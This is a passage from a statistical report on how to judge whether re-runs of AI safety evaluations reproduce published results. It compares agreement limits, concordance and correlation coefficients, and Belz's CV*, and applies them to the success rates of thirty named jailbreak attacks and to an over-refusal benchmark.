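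On the arcsine scale, the limits are −0.242 and +0.243. For an attack with a published rate of 95%, they give a range of 79.7% to 100%. The arcsine of the square root of 0.95 is 1.345. Subtracting 0.242 gives 1.103, whose squared sine is 0.797. Adding 0.243 to 1.345 gives 1.588, which is more than π/2, the angle for 100%, so the upper end is 100%.

In *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies* (1999), Bland and Altman dealt with changing scatter in another way, by letting the limits vary with the size of the measurement. Their method fits a straight line to the differences, then a second line to the sizes of the deviations from the first. The first line gives the bias at each level, and the second, multiplied by about 1.25, gives the standard deviation. The limits stay in percentage points but can exceed 100%.

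The table compares the ranges for two published rates.

| Method | Range for a re-run, published rate 95% | Range for a re-run, published rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple limits | 79% to 111% | 34% to 66% |
| Regression-based limits | 82% to 103% | 27% to 75% |
| Arcsine limits | 80% to 100% | 27% to 73% |

The two adjusted methods nearly agree, and both give a much wider range at 50% than the simple limits do. However, the ranges at 50% are based on little data, because only three of the thirty attacks had published rates below 60%.

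A team could also use percentiles instead of assuming a normal distribution, with 2.5% of the differences below the lower limit and 2.5% above the upper one. Thirty attacks are too few for this because 2.5% of thirty is less than one, so the limits depend almost entirely on the one or two most extreme results at each end. One common rule for calculating percentiles gives −13.0 and +17.4, and another gives the lowest and highest differences, −16.0 and +20.0. A range that covers 80% of the attacks is easier to support. Without the three largest differences in each direction, the differences for the other 24 attacks are between −8.5 and +13.5 points. But percentiles of the raw differences still give every attack the same range, whatever its success rate.

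The arcsine limits are probably the best choice when most results are above 80%. But their values in percentage points change with the published rate, so the team has to convert them for each rate that a reader may care about.

### Use and misuse in medicine

The 1986 paper is among the most cited in any field, with more than 27,000 citations by Altman and Bland's count in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, their later look back at it. To measure use rather than citations, Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, reviewed 210 studies from 2007 to 2009 that compared medical instruments. Limits of agreement were used in 178 of them (85%), and 99 of those used no other method. The true share may be lower, because the reviewers searched for papers containing the word "agreement", which researchers who know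 the method are more likely to use.

Twenty of the 210 studies relied only on methods that Zaki and colleagues consider inappropriate, such as correlation or a comparison of averages. In one, researchers tracked the movement of bones with implanted beads and with a computer model. No average difference between the two methods was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the model was excellent. With a sample of 17, even a sizeable bias might not have been significant, and an average difference near zero would not have ruled out large errors in individual measurements. Fang and colleagues make a similar inference when they cite a mean deviation of +0.26 points as evidence of "high fidelity".

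A study that uses the wrong statistics leaves it unknown whether its instrument is accurate, so some of the twenty instruments may have been accurate. Zaki and colleagues' data therefore don't support their warning that as many as one in ten supposedly validated instruments may be inaccurate.

Prostate size measurements show how a high correlation can hide poor agreement. Doctors usually measure the prostate with an ultrasound probe in the rectum, but patients would prefer a scan through the abdomen. Earlier studies had reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 between the two methods and treated this as good agreement. In *Application of Bland-Altman Method in Comparing Transrectal and Transabdominal Ultrasonography*, Babaei Jandaghi, Shakiba and colleagues (2015) scanned 40 patients both ways. The correlation was 0.99 and the average difference was only 1.5 mL, for glands that averaged about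 50 mL.

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept differences of up to 5 mL. The limits of agreement were −6.9 and +9.8 mL, so they advised against replacing the rectal scan. They gave no confidence intervals, but Bland and Altman's formula gives an interval of about 7.5 to 12.2 mL for the upper limit. That whole interval is above 5 mL, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the small sample. The same radiologist did both scans in one session, which could have made the results more alike, but the researchers withheld the records of each measurement from the radiologist to reduce this risk.

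The correlation was high because the patients' glands differed greatly in size. The standard deviation was about 25 mL for the volumes and about 4 mL for the differences, so an error large enough to matter to a patient was still small compared with the variation between patients. Published attacks also vary widely in strength, which would raise the correlation between reported and reproduced success rates in the same way.

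The study is also unusual in having fixed a margin in advance. Babaei Jandaghi and colleagues note that few such studies do.

### Criticisms and replies

The sports scientist Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, argues that the Bland-Altman plot can show a trend where none exists, and that researchers should abandon it. Hopkins simulated calibrating an instrument against a trusted standard and then compared the two on 400 new subjects. The instrument had no bias, but the plot of differences against averages sloped. An ordinary regression, which predicts the standard from the instrument, correctly showed no bias.

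The slope arises because the two measurements have different amounts of random error. In a simpler example from Hopkins, without calibration, two unbiased instruments measure a quantity that has a standard deviation of 5 units. One instrument has a random error of 1 unit and the other of 2. The noisier instrument gives more of the very high and very low readings, so it tends to read higher than the other when the average of the two readings is high, and lower when the average is low.

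The objection is mathematically correct, and Bland and Altman had conceded it in their 1995 paper. They added that the effect is noticeable only if one method has considerably more error than the other. In Hopkins's second example, the false trend has a slope of about 0.06 and a correlation of 0.13, too small to detect with thirty attacks. But considerable differences in error can easily arise in safety evaluations. If the original team used 500 prompts and the re-run used 50 to save money, the re-run would have about three times as much sampling error, and that difference alone might produce a slope on the plot.

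A 2021 reply, *Bland-Altman methods for comparing methods of measurement and response to criticisms*, argues that Hopkins used the method to validate a predictive model, which it was not designed to do, and misused regression with a predictor that contains measurement error. Alan Batterham, who reviewed Hopkins's paper, had made a similar point in a published commentary, attributing part of the false trend to the kind of regression used to calibrate the instrument.

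Much of the dispute depends on whether one of the two measurements is a trusted standard. Hopkins says that most validation studies in biomedicine have one, in which case it makes sense to predict the standard from the new instrument. Bland and Altman were considering two methods, neither of which is certain to be right. A re-run of a safety evaluation is closer to their case, since the published rate may also contain errors. The related argument over the horizontal axis continues, and Cesana and Antonelli (2023) ask in the subtitle of *Bland and Altman agreement method* whether it is "an endless tale".

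Regression is still useful for forecasting a re-run's rate from the published one. For the thirty attacks, it predicts a re-run rate of about 92% for an attack published at 95%, and about 59% for one published at 50%. These forecasts account for the tendency of unusually high or low published rates to be followed by less extreme ones. But they do not show that the new program treats strong and weak attacks differently, because luck in the published rates would produce the same pattern.

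Both sides agree that repeated measurements would help. Thirty pairs of single results can't show whether a slope on the plot is more than an effect of unequal random error. If a team ran each original program and each new program twice, it could estimate the random error of each and check this.

If the team averages each program's two runs before comparing the programs, some of the random error cancels out, and the limits become too narrow for anyone who will run the attack only once. Bland and Altman correct the variance of the differences between averages by adding, for each method, a quarter of the variance of the differences between its repeats. For the peak flow meters, the standard deviation of the differences was 33.2 litres a minute after averaging and 37.7 after the correction, close to the 38.8 they had found from single readings.

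## Correlation and concordance coefficients

Limits of agreement are in percentage points, so a reader still has to decide whether a range of −15.9 to +16.4 is narrow enough. A correlation coefficient puts any set of paired results on a scale whose maximum is 1, which seems to spare the reader that decision. The most common is Pearson's correlation (r), the covariance of the two sets of results divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when a plot of one set against the other is a rising straight line, and 0 when the two sets have no linear relation. Zaki and colleagues reviewed 210 instrument comparisons, 58 of which used Pearson's correlation to judge agreement.

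### Why a high correlation is not agreement

Bland and Altman pointed out in 1986 that results on any rising straight line are perfectly correlated, but they agree perfectly only if they lie on the line of equality. If every re-run of an attack gives a success rate exactly 20 percentage points below the published one, the correlation is 1, although no result agrees with its original. The correlation is also 1 if every re-run gives exactly half the published rate.

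Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, use simulated data to show that correlation does not detect a constant difference between two sets of measurements. They generated 100 true values and added random error twice, which gave two unbiased measurements of each value with a correlation of 0.86. Adding 2 units to one set of measurements left the correlation at 0.86. They also cite a real comparison of X-ray and photon scanners for bone density, where r was 0.98 even though one scanner read higher than the other for nearly every patient.

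A correlation can also be high despite a lot of scatter. One example in the 1986 paper compares two methods of estimating gestational age at birth. Babies at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other, yet r was 0.85. In another example, researchers found a correlation of 0.992 between two peak flow meters. They then connected the meters so that both measured the same breath, and reported a "material improvement" to 0.996. If that increase is material, a correlation of 0.85 is not impressive.

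A statistically significant correlation doesn't show that two methods agree, since methods designed to measure the same thing would almost certainly be related. Zaki and colleagues list a study of three ways to measure dietary fat in 658 people. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.58, all with p-values below 0.001, and its researchers concluded that the methods had good concordance. With so many people, even a correlation of 0.18 is highly significant.

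### Lin's coefficient

The statistician Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). According to CTSpedia's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, Lin argued that a measure of reproducibility should cover both how linear the relation is and how close the fitted line is to the line of equality (intercept 0, slope 1).

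Researchers could already check for agreement by fitting a regression and testing whether its intercept differed from 0 and its slope from 1. R-bloggers' *Concordance Correlation Coefficient* summarises Lin's objection that noisier data pass this test more easily. If the scatter is tiny, the test can reject a slope of 1.01 even though no pair of results differs by more than a point. If the scatter is large, the slope estimate is so uncertain that the test rarely rejects anything, even when agreement is poor.

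Another weakness of the test is that its result can depend on which set of rates is the predictor. For the thirty attacks that Fang and colleagues reproduced, regressing the reproduced rates on the reported ones gives a slope of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.93), so the test would reject agreement. Swapping the two sets of rates gives a slope of 0.96 (0.73 to 1.20), so the test would not reject it. Bland and Altman explain that random error in the predictor pulls the slope below 1 in either regression. In their simulated data, which had no bias, the slope was 0.84 and differed significantly from 1.

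Lin's coefficient avoids the test by combining shift and scatter in one formula:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + squared difference of means)

Here x is the reported result and y is the reproduced result. A difference between the means increases the denominator, which lowers the coefficient. A difference between the variances also lowers the coefficient, because twice the covariance can equal the sum of the variances only if the variances are equal and the correlation is perfect.

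NCSS's *Lin’s Concordance Correlation Coefficient* derives the formula from the squared differences between the pairs. The average squared difference is zero if all pairs match, and the coefficient converts it to a scale on which 1 is perfect:

concordance = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected if x and y were uncorrelated)

This version has the same denominator as the first one. It is the average squared difference a team could expect if it randomly shuffled the reproduced rates among the attacks. A coefficient of 0 therefore means that the re-runs match their own originals no better than they match the originals of other attacks.

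The coefficient is also the product of Pearson's correlation and a bias correction. MedCalc's *Concordance correlation coefficient* describes the correlation as a measure of precision, meaning how close the points are to their best-fitting line, and the bias correction as a measure of accuracy, meaning how close that line is to the line of equality. VSNi, which publishes the statistical program Genstat, gives the correction as 2 / (v + 1/v + u²), where v is the ratio of the two standard deviations and u is the difference between the means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The correction reaches its maximum of 1 when the means are equal and the standard deviations are equal, so the concordance can never be larger in absolute value than the correlation.

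### Results for the thirty attacks

Fang and colleagues give no correlation or concordance coefficient, but their two columns of rates are enough to calculate both. With a divisor of 30, as in NCSS's formula, the variance is 229.1 for the reported rates and 177.4 for the reproduced ones, and the covariance is 170.5. The means differ by 0.26 points, which adds only 0.07 to the denominator when squared. The concordance coefficient is 2 × 170.5 / (229.1 + 177.4 + 0.07), or 0.84.

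Pearson's correlation is 0.85 and the bias correction is 0.99. Most of the small correction is due to the re-run rates being slightly less spread out than the original rates. Almost all the disagreement is scatter, as the bias and the root mean square error also show.

The root mean square difference between the reported and reproduced rates is 8.1 points. If the reproduced rates were shuffled, it would be about 20.2 points. The concordance coefficient is therefore 1 − (8.1/20.2)² = 0.84. Comparing the two differences is more informative than asking whether 0.84 is close to 1.

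The two factors matter because very different results can have the same concordance. If all thirty re-runs had come out exactly 9.4 points too low, the concordance would also have been 0.84, but with a correlation of 1 and a bias correction of 0.84. Adding 9.4 points to each re-run would produce perfect agreement, whereas no such correction would help with the actual results. If every re-run were instead shifted by 20 points, Pearson's correlation would still be 1, but the concordance would fall to 0.53.

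With only thirty attacks, the estimate of the coefficient is imprecise. Lin's method for a confidence interval first applies an inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the distribution of the estimate closer to normal. The concordance of 0.84 becomes 1.22, with a standard error of 0.18. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.92. This interval is only rough, because the method assumes normally distributed results and success rates that cluster near 100% are far from normal.

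### The intraclass correlation

Many researchers use an older coefficient, the intraclass correlation, for the same purpose. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between attacks, and the rest comes from differences between results for the same attack. Unlike Pearson's correlation, it can handle more than two runs of each attack.

The intraclass correlation has several versions, which can give very different values. The absolute-agreement version counts a constant shift as error, while the consistency version ignores it. *A scoping review of statistical methods*, which covers comparisons with repeated measurements, includes a simulation in which the limits of agreement were about −1,127 and +55, so one method clearly read much lower than the other. The consistency version was 0.99 and the absolute-agreement version was 0.86. If a paper reports an intraclass correlation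 without naming the version, readers cannot tell whether the coefficient would have detected a lenient judge.

For two runs per attack, the absolute version nearly equals Lin's coefficient, and the differences come mainly from how the formulas adjust for sample size. A simple version that treats the two runs as interchangeable gives 0.84 for the thirty attacks, the same as Lin's coefficient. Zaki and colleagues report Bland and Altman's criticism that this calculation treats the two methods as randomly drawn from a larger population of methods. That assumption is reasonable for ten repeats of one evaluation by one team, but an original and its reproduction are two specific procedures, and a reader may well want to know which gives higher results.

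### Verbal scales that contradict each other

A coefficient is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers often use a scale that describes it in words. MedCalc reproduces a scale that McBride proposed in 2005 for Lin's coefficient. Agreement is poor below 0.90, moderate from 0.90 to 0.95, substantial from 0.95 to 0.99, and almost perfect above 0.99. On this scale, the thirty re-runs' coefficient of 0.84 indicates poor agreement with the originals.

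Another common scale comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch on kappa, a coefficient of agreement between raters who sort items into categories, such as two judges who label the same responses as refusals or answers. CBU statistics Wiki's *Benchmarks for kappa* lists 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial agreement and 0.81 to 1.00 as almost perfect. On that scale, the thirty re-runs agree almost perfectly with their originals.

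Researchers apply both scales to Lin's coefficient. *Reliable Measurements of the β-Amyloid Pool in Blood* compared three laboratories' readings of the same blood samples and called values above 0.81 almost perfect. *Comparing Two‐Dimensional Ellipsoid Model Variants in Estimating Three‐Dimensional Echocardiographic Right Ventricular Volume*, a study of heart scans in dogs, used McBride's bands. A value of 0.85 would count as almost perfect in the first study and poor in the second. One analysis in the scoping review found a concordance of 0.85, almost the same as for the thirty attacks, and described it as weak agreement.

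The intraclass correlation has its own scales, and *Validation of a novel multi-exercise approach to isometric resistance training* uses one that rates 0.75 to 0.90 as good. A coefficient of 0.84 for the same thirty attacks could therefore count as poor, good or almost perfect, depending on the scale.

The kappa scale is the hardest to justify here because it was designed for categorical data. McBride designed his for continuous measurements, but neither scale's cut-offs were set with jailbreaks in mind. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* argues that a label should reflect the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the coefficient. The interval of 0.69 to 0.92 runs from poor to moderate on McBride's scale, and from substantial to almost perfect on the kappa scale.

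According to *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, researchers can use Lin's coefficient even when an acceptable difference is very difficult or impossible to define, but it can be very hard to tell whether the coefficient is large enough. A team that uses a verbal scale instead of setting an equivalence margin is still adopting a margin, which someone else chose for other data.

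### The effect of range

All these coefficients depend on how much the attacks differ from one another, which is the most serious problem for any fixed scale. A team might reasonably want to look only at strong attacks. The table splits the thirty attacks at a reported success rate of 80%.

| Statistic | All 30 attacks | 21 attacks reported at 80% or more | Other 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of reported rates | 15.4 | 5.2 | 12.8 |
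| Bias | +0.3 | −2.1 | +5.7 |
| Mean absolute error | 5.9 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Standard deviation of differences | 8.2 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Concordance | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The 21 strong attacks have smaller errors than the full set but much lower concordance. Their concordance is also lower than that of the nine weaker attacks, whose differences vary about twice as much. The two groups together make up the full set, but each has a concordance well below that of the full set.

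Restricting the set to strong attacks reduces the average squared difference from 65.5 to 31.1, but the concordance still falls from 0.84 to 0.56 because the errors grow relative to what shuffling would produce. The strong attacks have such similar success rates that shuffling them would give an expected average squared difference of only 70.0, compared with 406.5 before the restriction. The observed difference therefore rises from 16% of the shuffled figure to 44%.

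Bland and Altman found the same pattern in their peak flow readings. The correlation was 0.94 overall, 0.88 for people below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 for people above. They thought it absurd to conclude that agreement was worse in each group than overall. In their simulated data, splitting the sample reduced the correlation from 0.86 to about 0.6 in both halves.

Choosing varied cases can also raise the coefficient. Bland and Altman (2003) describe a study that compared ultrasound estimates of babies' weights with their birthweights. It included many more small babies than a normal sample of births would, and the standard deviation of the birthweights was 1,050 g, compared with 560 g in an unselected population. Including more small babies is a sensible way to test the method over its full range, but it raises the correlation. In a safety study, adding a few attacks that almost never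 work would have the same effect, because both teams would find success rates near zero for them.

The accuracy needed to meet a fixed cut-off therefore varies widely between sets of attacks. If the re-runs had the same mean and spread as the published rates, reaching McBride's threshold of 0.90 would require a root mean square error of no more than about 6.8 points for all thirty attacks, but 2.3 points for the 21 strong ones. Chance alone could exceed the lower limit. With 100 prompts per run, two faithful runs of the strong attacks would differ by about 3.7 points, which corresponds to a concordance of about 0.74, so even a perfect copy of the original programs would probably show poor agreement on McBride's scale.

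### Regression to the mean

The split at 80% also appears to reveal a bias. The re-runs averaged 2.1 points below the published rates for the strong attacks and 5.7 points above them for the others. Much of this is probably regression to the mean. Published rates partly reflect chance, so groups of attacks selected by those rates tend to move back toward the average when re-run. The same effect produces a downward slope in a plot of the differences against the published rates.

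The correlation gives a rough estimate of how much regression to the mean to expect. If the two sets of rates had the same spread, a correlation of 0.85 would put the average re-run about 15% closer to the overall mean than its original. The reported rates average 92.5% in the strong group and 64.3% in the other, a gap of 28.2 points, and about 15% of that is 4.3 points. The two groups' biases differ by 7.8 points, so regression to the mean could account for more than half of the difference. The remaining 3.5 points are less than the standard error of that difference, about 3.9 points.

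Most of the pattern disappears when the attacks are split by their reproduced rates instead. The bias is then −0.1 for the 22 attacks at 80% or more and +1.2 for the other eight. A team that wants to study strong attacks separately should choose them using data other than the result it is trying to reproduce, such as a third set of runs.

### When the purpose is to rank

A coefficient can reasonably depend on range if it is meant to measure reliability rather than agreement. *When to use agreement versus reliability measures* (2006) distinguishes these two purposes of repeating a measurement. Agreement is how close the repeated results are, and reliability is whether the measurements can distinguish the objects of study despite measurement error. For reliability, an error's size matters only relative to how much the objects differ.

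A company choosing between models may care more about their order than about their exact success rates. Fang and colleagues also ran their thirty attacks against ten models, with one benchmark and one judge. The average success rate was 78.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 74.5% for GPT-4o, 71.4% for Qwen3-14B, 29.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.1% for GPT-OSS-120B. If a re-run moved each average up or down by as much as 3 points, the order of the first three models could change, but GPT-5.1 would remain far below them. The effect of an error on the ranking depends on how far apart the models' scores are, and a coefficient that takes the spread into account reflects this.

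On this view, the fall from 0.84 to 0.56 is correct, because the re-runs of the 21 strong attacks are closer to their originals but less useful for deciding which of those attacks is strongest. This defence works only if the set of attacks is the one somebody wants to rank. It is weak for the thirty published rates, which come from different models and benchmarks. Part of the spread that raises the coefficient reflects those differences and is no basis for ranking the attacks.

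To compare rankings, a team can use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the rates. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's correlation calculated on the ranks, and it is 0.78 for the thirty attacks. Kendall's coefficient is calculated by taking the number of pairs of attacks that are in the same order in both sets of results, subtracting the number whose order is reversed, and dividing by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. It is 0.61 for the same attacks.

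The counts behind Kendall's coefficient are easier to interpret than the coefficient. Of the 425 pairs without ties, 82 (19%) changed order in the re-run. When the reported rates were at least 10 points apart, 26 of 236 pairs (11%) changed order, and 20 of those involved SATA-MLM or JailExpert, two attacks that did much better in the re-run. When the reported rates were less than 10 points apart, 56 of 189 pairs (30%) changed order. The order of two attacks that are only a few points apart in a table is therefore unreliable.

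Ranks exaggerate small differences where many results are close together. TrojFill lost 9.5 points in the re-run and fell from 4th to joint 15th. ISA lost 16 points, the most of any attack, but fell only from 25th to 29th because few attacks had similar scores.

*Measuring welfare in rearing piglets*, a study of whether inspectors' findings stay the same between farm visits, reports Spearman's coefficient, the intraclass correlation and limits of agreement. It treats either coefficient as good at 0.70 or above, and the limits as acceptable if they are within ±10 on a percentage scale. By those standards, the thirty re-runs have good reliability but unacceptable agreement, and the two results are compatible.

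Rank correlation is insensitive to even more kinds of change in the rates than Pearson's correlation. It stays at 1 if every re-run is 20 points lower, or if the rates change in any other way that preserves their order. It is therefore unsuitable when the level of the rate matters, for example when a developer has promised to release a model only if attacks succeed less than 5% of the time. A new judge that doubled every success rate could push several of ten models over that limit while leaving their ranking intact. Some changes of judge also reverse the ranking.

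## The coefficient of variation used in language-processing research

Limits of agreement and correlation coefficients describe a whole set of attacks, so they can't be calculated from one original result and one re-run. Researchers in natural language processing often have only one re-run of an evaluation, or at best two or three. Anya Belz, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, developed quantified reproducibility assessment for this situation. Its main statistic is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the repeated results divided by their mean.

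### The case for a single number

Verdicts that a result was or was not reproduced, the usual alternative to the coefficient of variation, can be inconsistent, as they were among the four teams that re-ran the essay-grading program. In *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP*, Belz (2022) also objects that "not reproduced" covers both small and large differences from the original result. Belz proposes that language researchers follow metrologists, who avoid such verdicts by treating reproducibility as a matter of precision.

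The method also requires recording the measurement conditions. Belz sorts these into conditions of the object (the system's code and training), the method (what the score means and which program computes it) and the procedure (the test set and who ran the evaluation). In a jailbreak evaluation, they would include the target model, the judge and the prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends that teams keep the judge's version, instructions and success threshold, along with failed calls and retries, which would provide much of this information.

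A team that can still run the original evaluation should first repeat it unchanged to find the baseline variation. It then changes a condition, and the increase in the coefficient estimates the effect of the change. The weighings of the ancient neck ring in the British Museum are an example, although Belz had to reconstruct the comparison from old records. The coefficient is 2.61% for all seven weighings, 0.52% for the four made in 2021 on two scales after the cleaning, and 0.11% and 0% for the pairs from each scale.

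### The formula

Belz's version of the coefficient, written CV*, is adjusted for small samples:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / |m|

Here n is the number of results and m is their mean. The term s* is the ordinary standard deviation divided by a correction factor, because small samples tend to underestimate the spread. The factor is 0.798 for two results and 0.886 for three.

The attack SATA-MLM had a reported success rate of 68% and a reproduced rate of 88%. The mean is 78 and the standard deviation is 14.1, which the correction raises to 17.7. Dividing the corrected value by 78 and multiplying by 1.125 and 100 gives a CV* of 25.6.

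With two results, the corrections almost cancel out, and CV* is 99.7 times the difference between the results divided by their mean. This is roughly the difference as a percentage of the mean. CV* can't exceed 199.4, which it reaches when one result is zero.

Any estimate of precision from two results is very imprecise, whatever the formula. Belz recommends at least three results but gives an example with two, in which people rated the clarity of computer-written football reports. The standard deviation was 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation cannot be negative. CV* alone also doesn't show whether a repeat scored better or worse than its original. In the review by Belz and colleagues, 59% of the repeats that differed from their originals scored worse.

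### Four types of result

Papers usually report more than single scores. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025), the most recent full description of the method, distinguishes four types of result and assigns measures to each. The safety examples in the table were added for this report.

| Type | Example from a safety evaluation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| I: single score | One attack's success rate | CV* |
| II: set of scores | Success rates of ten models | Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations |
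| III: labels | The judge's label for each response | Kappa, or Krippendorff's alpha for more than two experiments |
| IV: findings | Model A refuses more often than model B | Share of pairs of systems in the same order (P) |

For labels, the method treats each experiment as one rater and measures how far the raters agree beyond chance. For findings, P is the proportion of pairs of systems that both experiments put in the same order. With three or more experiments, the count covers every pair of experiments, so the original has no special status. Belz argues that this is right because two re-runs can disagree with each other as much as with the original.

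The largest body of results comes from ReproHum, a project in which laboratories re-ran published experiments where people judged computer-written text. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, list 26 sets of results from three years. They call a CV* of up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. Strictly by those cut-offs, 8 sets were good, 13 medium and 5 poor, with CV* ranging from 1.1 to 149.7. The cut-offs come from experience with human judges, and Belz expects a CV* below about 1 for automatic scoring of identical outputs.

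The two worst values came from experiments in which people counted things, and Belz and colleagues cite the counting as an explanation. In one of those experiments, evaluators counted contradicted facts, and the CV* was 84.8. In a companion experiment, the same numbers of evaluators counted supported facts, and the CV* was 11.9, so counting alone cannot explain the difference. If contradictions were rarer, as seems likely, their smaller mean would have raised the coefficient even if the counts had been equally far apart.

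### Rates and their complements

A small mean is a particular problem for safety rates, because the same data can have a small or large mean depending on which outcome the rate counts. Inspect Evals' re-run of *FORTRESS* gives an over-refusal score of 2.3%, against a published 0.76%. The difference is 1.54 points and the mean is 1.53, so CV* is 100.4, which is very poor. If the same labels are reported as compliance rates, the results are 97.7% and 99.24%. The difference is still 1.54 points, but the mean is now 98.47, so CV* is 1.56, which is excellent.

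A rate and its complement (100% minus the rate) have the same coefficient only if the mean is 50%. Otherwise the rarer outcome has the higher coefficient. The table shows the coefficients for five pairs, calculated with the exact formula.

| Original and re-run | CV* as published | CV* of the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal, 0.76% and 2.3% | 100.4 | 1.6 |
| SATA-MLM attack success, 68% and 88% | 25.6 | 90.6 |
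| FlipAttack success, 100% and 98% | 2.0 | 199.4 |
| Non-toxic texts, 95.7% and 99.9% | 4.3 | 190.3 |
| Definitions with errors, 16% and 57% | 112.0 | 64.4 |

FlipAttack reaches the maximum because the model resisted 0% of requests in the original study and 2% in the re-run. A resistance rate of 0.1% or 100% in the re-run would have given the same result. If an attack's success rate is 100% both times, as with GTA, CV* is 0 when calculated from success rates and undefined when calculated from resistance rates.

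The fourth row comes from Lorandi and Belz's *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024). They re-ran systems that steer a language model towards a given topic or mood, or away from toxic language. Across 13 measures, the mean CV* for the two systems with a single target was 1.15. Changing just one of those measures, from the share of non-toxic texts to the share of toxic ones, would have raised the mean to about 11.9.

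The choice between error rates and error-free rates can also change which system seems more reproducible. The last row of the table comes from an experiment in which people checked scientific definitions for errors. For two other systems in that experiment, the error rates went from 33% to 51% and from 67% to 54%. The coefficients for these error rates are 42.7 and 21.4, so the second system seems more reproducible. The coefficients for the error-free rates are 30.9 and 32.8, which makes the first system seem more reproducible.

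The coefficient depends on where a scale starts, so Belz requires researchers to shift every scale to begin at zero. The football reports had a CV* for clarity of 11.0 on the original scale of 1 to 7, and 13.2 on a scale of 0 to 6. This rule works for ratings, but it does not determine whether to use the percentage of refusals or of compliance, since both start at zero. The neck ring does not have this problem, because a weight has only one zero and no complement.

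The statistics based on absolute differences don't have this weakness. If x is the reported rate and y the reproduced one, the difference between the complements is (100 − y) − (100 − x), or x − y, so only the sign changes. For the thirty attacks of Fang and colleagues, the bias would go from +0.26 to −0.26 points, and the published mean absolute error of 5.7 points would not change. The limits of agreement would go from −15.9 and +16.4 to −16.4 and +15.9. The concordance coefficient would stay at 0.84, because taking complements leaves both variances, the covariance and the squared difference of the means unchanged.

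American health statisticians met the same difficulty with the relative standard error, an estimate's standard error divided by the estimate. CDC's *Reliability of Estimates* explains that this measure is too strict for very small proportions and too lenient for very large ones. The National Center for Health Statistics no longer uses it to decide which proportions are reliable enough to publish, though it still uses it for means. Its new rules for proportions combine the absolute and relative widths of a confidence interval. The relative width has the same flaw, so a proportion can pass when its complement fails. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) includes a rule for such cases, under which the agency publishes the proportion with a footnote that the complement may be unreliable.

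A relative measure has some merit when failures are rare. A model that produces toxic text 4.3% of the time is much worse than one that does so 0.1% of the time, but their rates of non-toxic text, 95.7% and 99.9%, look alike. A team that wants to stress this difference can calculate CV* for the harmful outcome and say that it did. But it then can't compare the value with coefficients for success rates near 90%, and the coefficient's main purpose was comparison across studies. A simpler remedy is to report s* without dividing by the mean. For both the over-refusal scores and the compliance rates, s* is 1.4 points.

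### What the recorded conditions add

The rest of the scheme doesn't depend on the coefficient. Belz collected eight results for each of eleven variants of the essay-grading program. In the four experiments that used the same test data and random seed, 71% of the pairs of variants came out in the same order. In the other four, which differed in these respects, 56% did. Making this comparison requires knowing each experiment's test data and seed as well as its scores.

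The record also helps to check conclusions drawn from the coefficient, including one of Belz's. A variant that represented words as lists of numbers, known as embeddings, had a CV* of 17.0, while one that used grammatical relations had 4.5. Belz concluded that the embeddings were particularly hard to reproduce. But seven of the eight embedding scores were between 0.658 and 0.693, on a scale from 0 to 1. The eighth was 0.391, from a team that had rewritten the program and split the test data differently. Without the rewritten program, CV* is 2.5 for the embeddings and still 4.5 for the grammatical relations. The rewritten program or the different data split is therefore a more likely cause of the high CV* than embeddings in general.

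### How a finding survives when the numbers move

In one ReproHum experiment, five people rated the readability of questions and answers for children's stories. The system under test scored 4.71 out of 5 in the original and 3.85 in the re-run. The score of a comparison system fell from 4.08 to 3.14, and that of the human-written text from 4.95 to 4.38. The mean CV* was 25.9, which indicates medium reproducibility, close to poor, but all three pairwise rankings stayed the same and P was 1.

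The ranking of two systems depends only on the gap between their scores, so a change that affects both equally does not change the ranking. The new raters were stricter with every system. The tested system lost 0.86 points and its rival lost 0.94, so the tested system's lead grew slightly, from 0.63 to 0.71. The ranking would have changed only if the tested system had lost at least 0.63 points more than its rival.

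P ignores the size of the gap. Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, re-ran an evaluation of a program that flags words a machine translation has left out or added. In the original study, the program was right more often about omissions than about additions, by 34.0 percentage points. In the re-run, the gap was 12.3 points. The finding held, but the share of flagged omissions that were real fell from 36% to 14%, a big difference for an editor who has to check them.

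When two systems score close together, a reproduction that reverses the original finding can have a lower CV*, meaning closer agreement, than one that confirms it. Two laboratories repeated a comparison of two summarising programs in which judges ranked the better summary 1 and the other 2. The average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original, 1.27 and 1.33 at the first laboratory, and 1.49 and 1.46 at the second. The second laboratory reversed the order of the programs, yet its CV* was 23.3, compared with 43.5 for the first.

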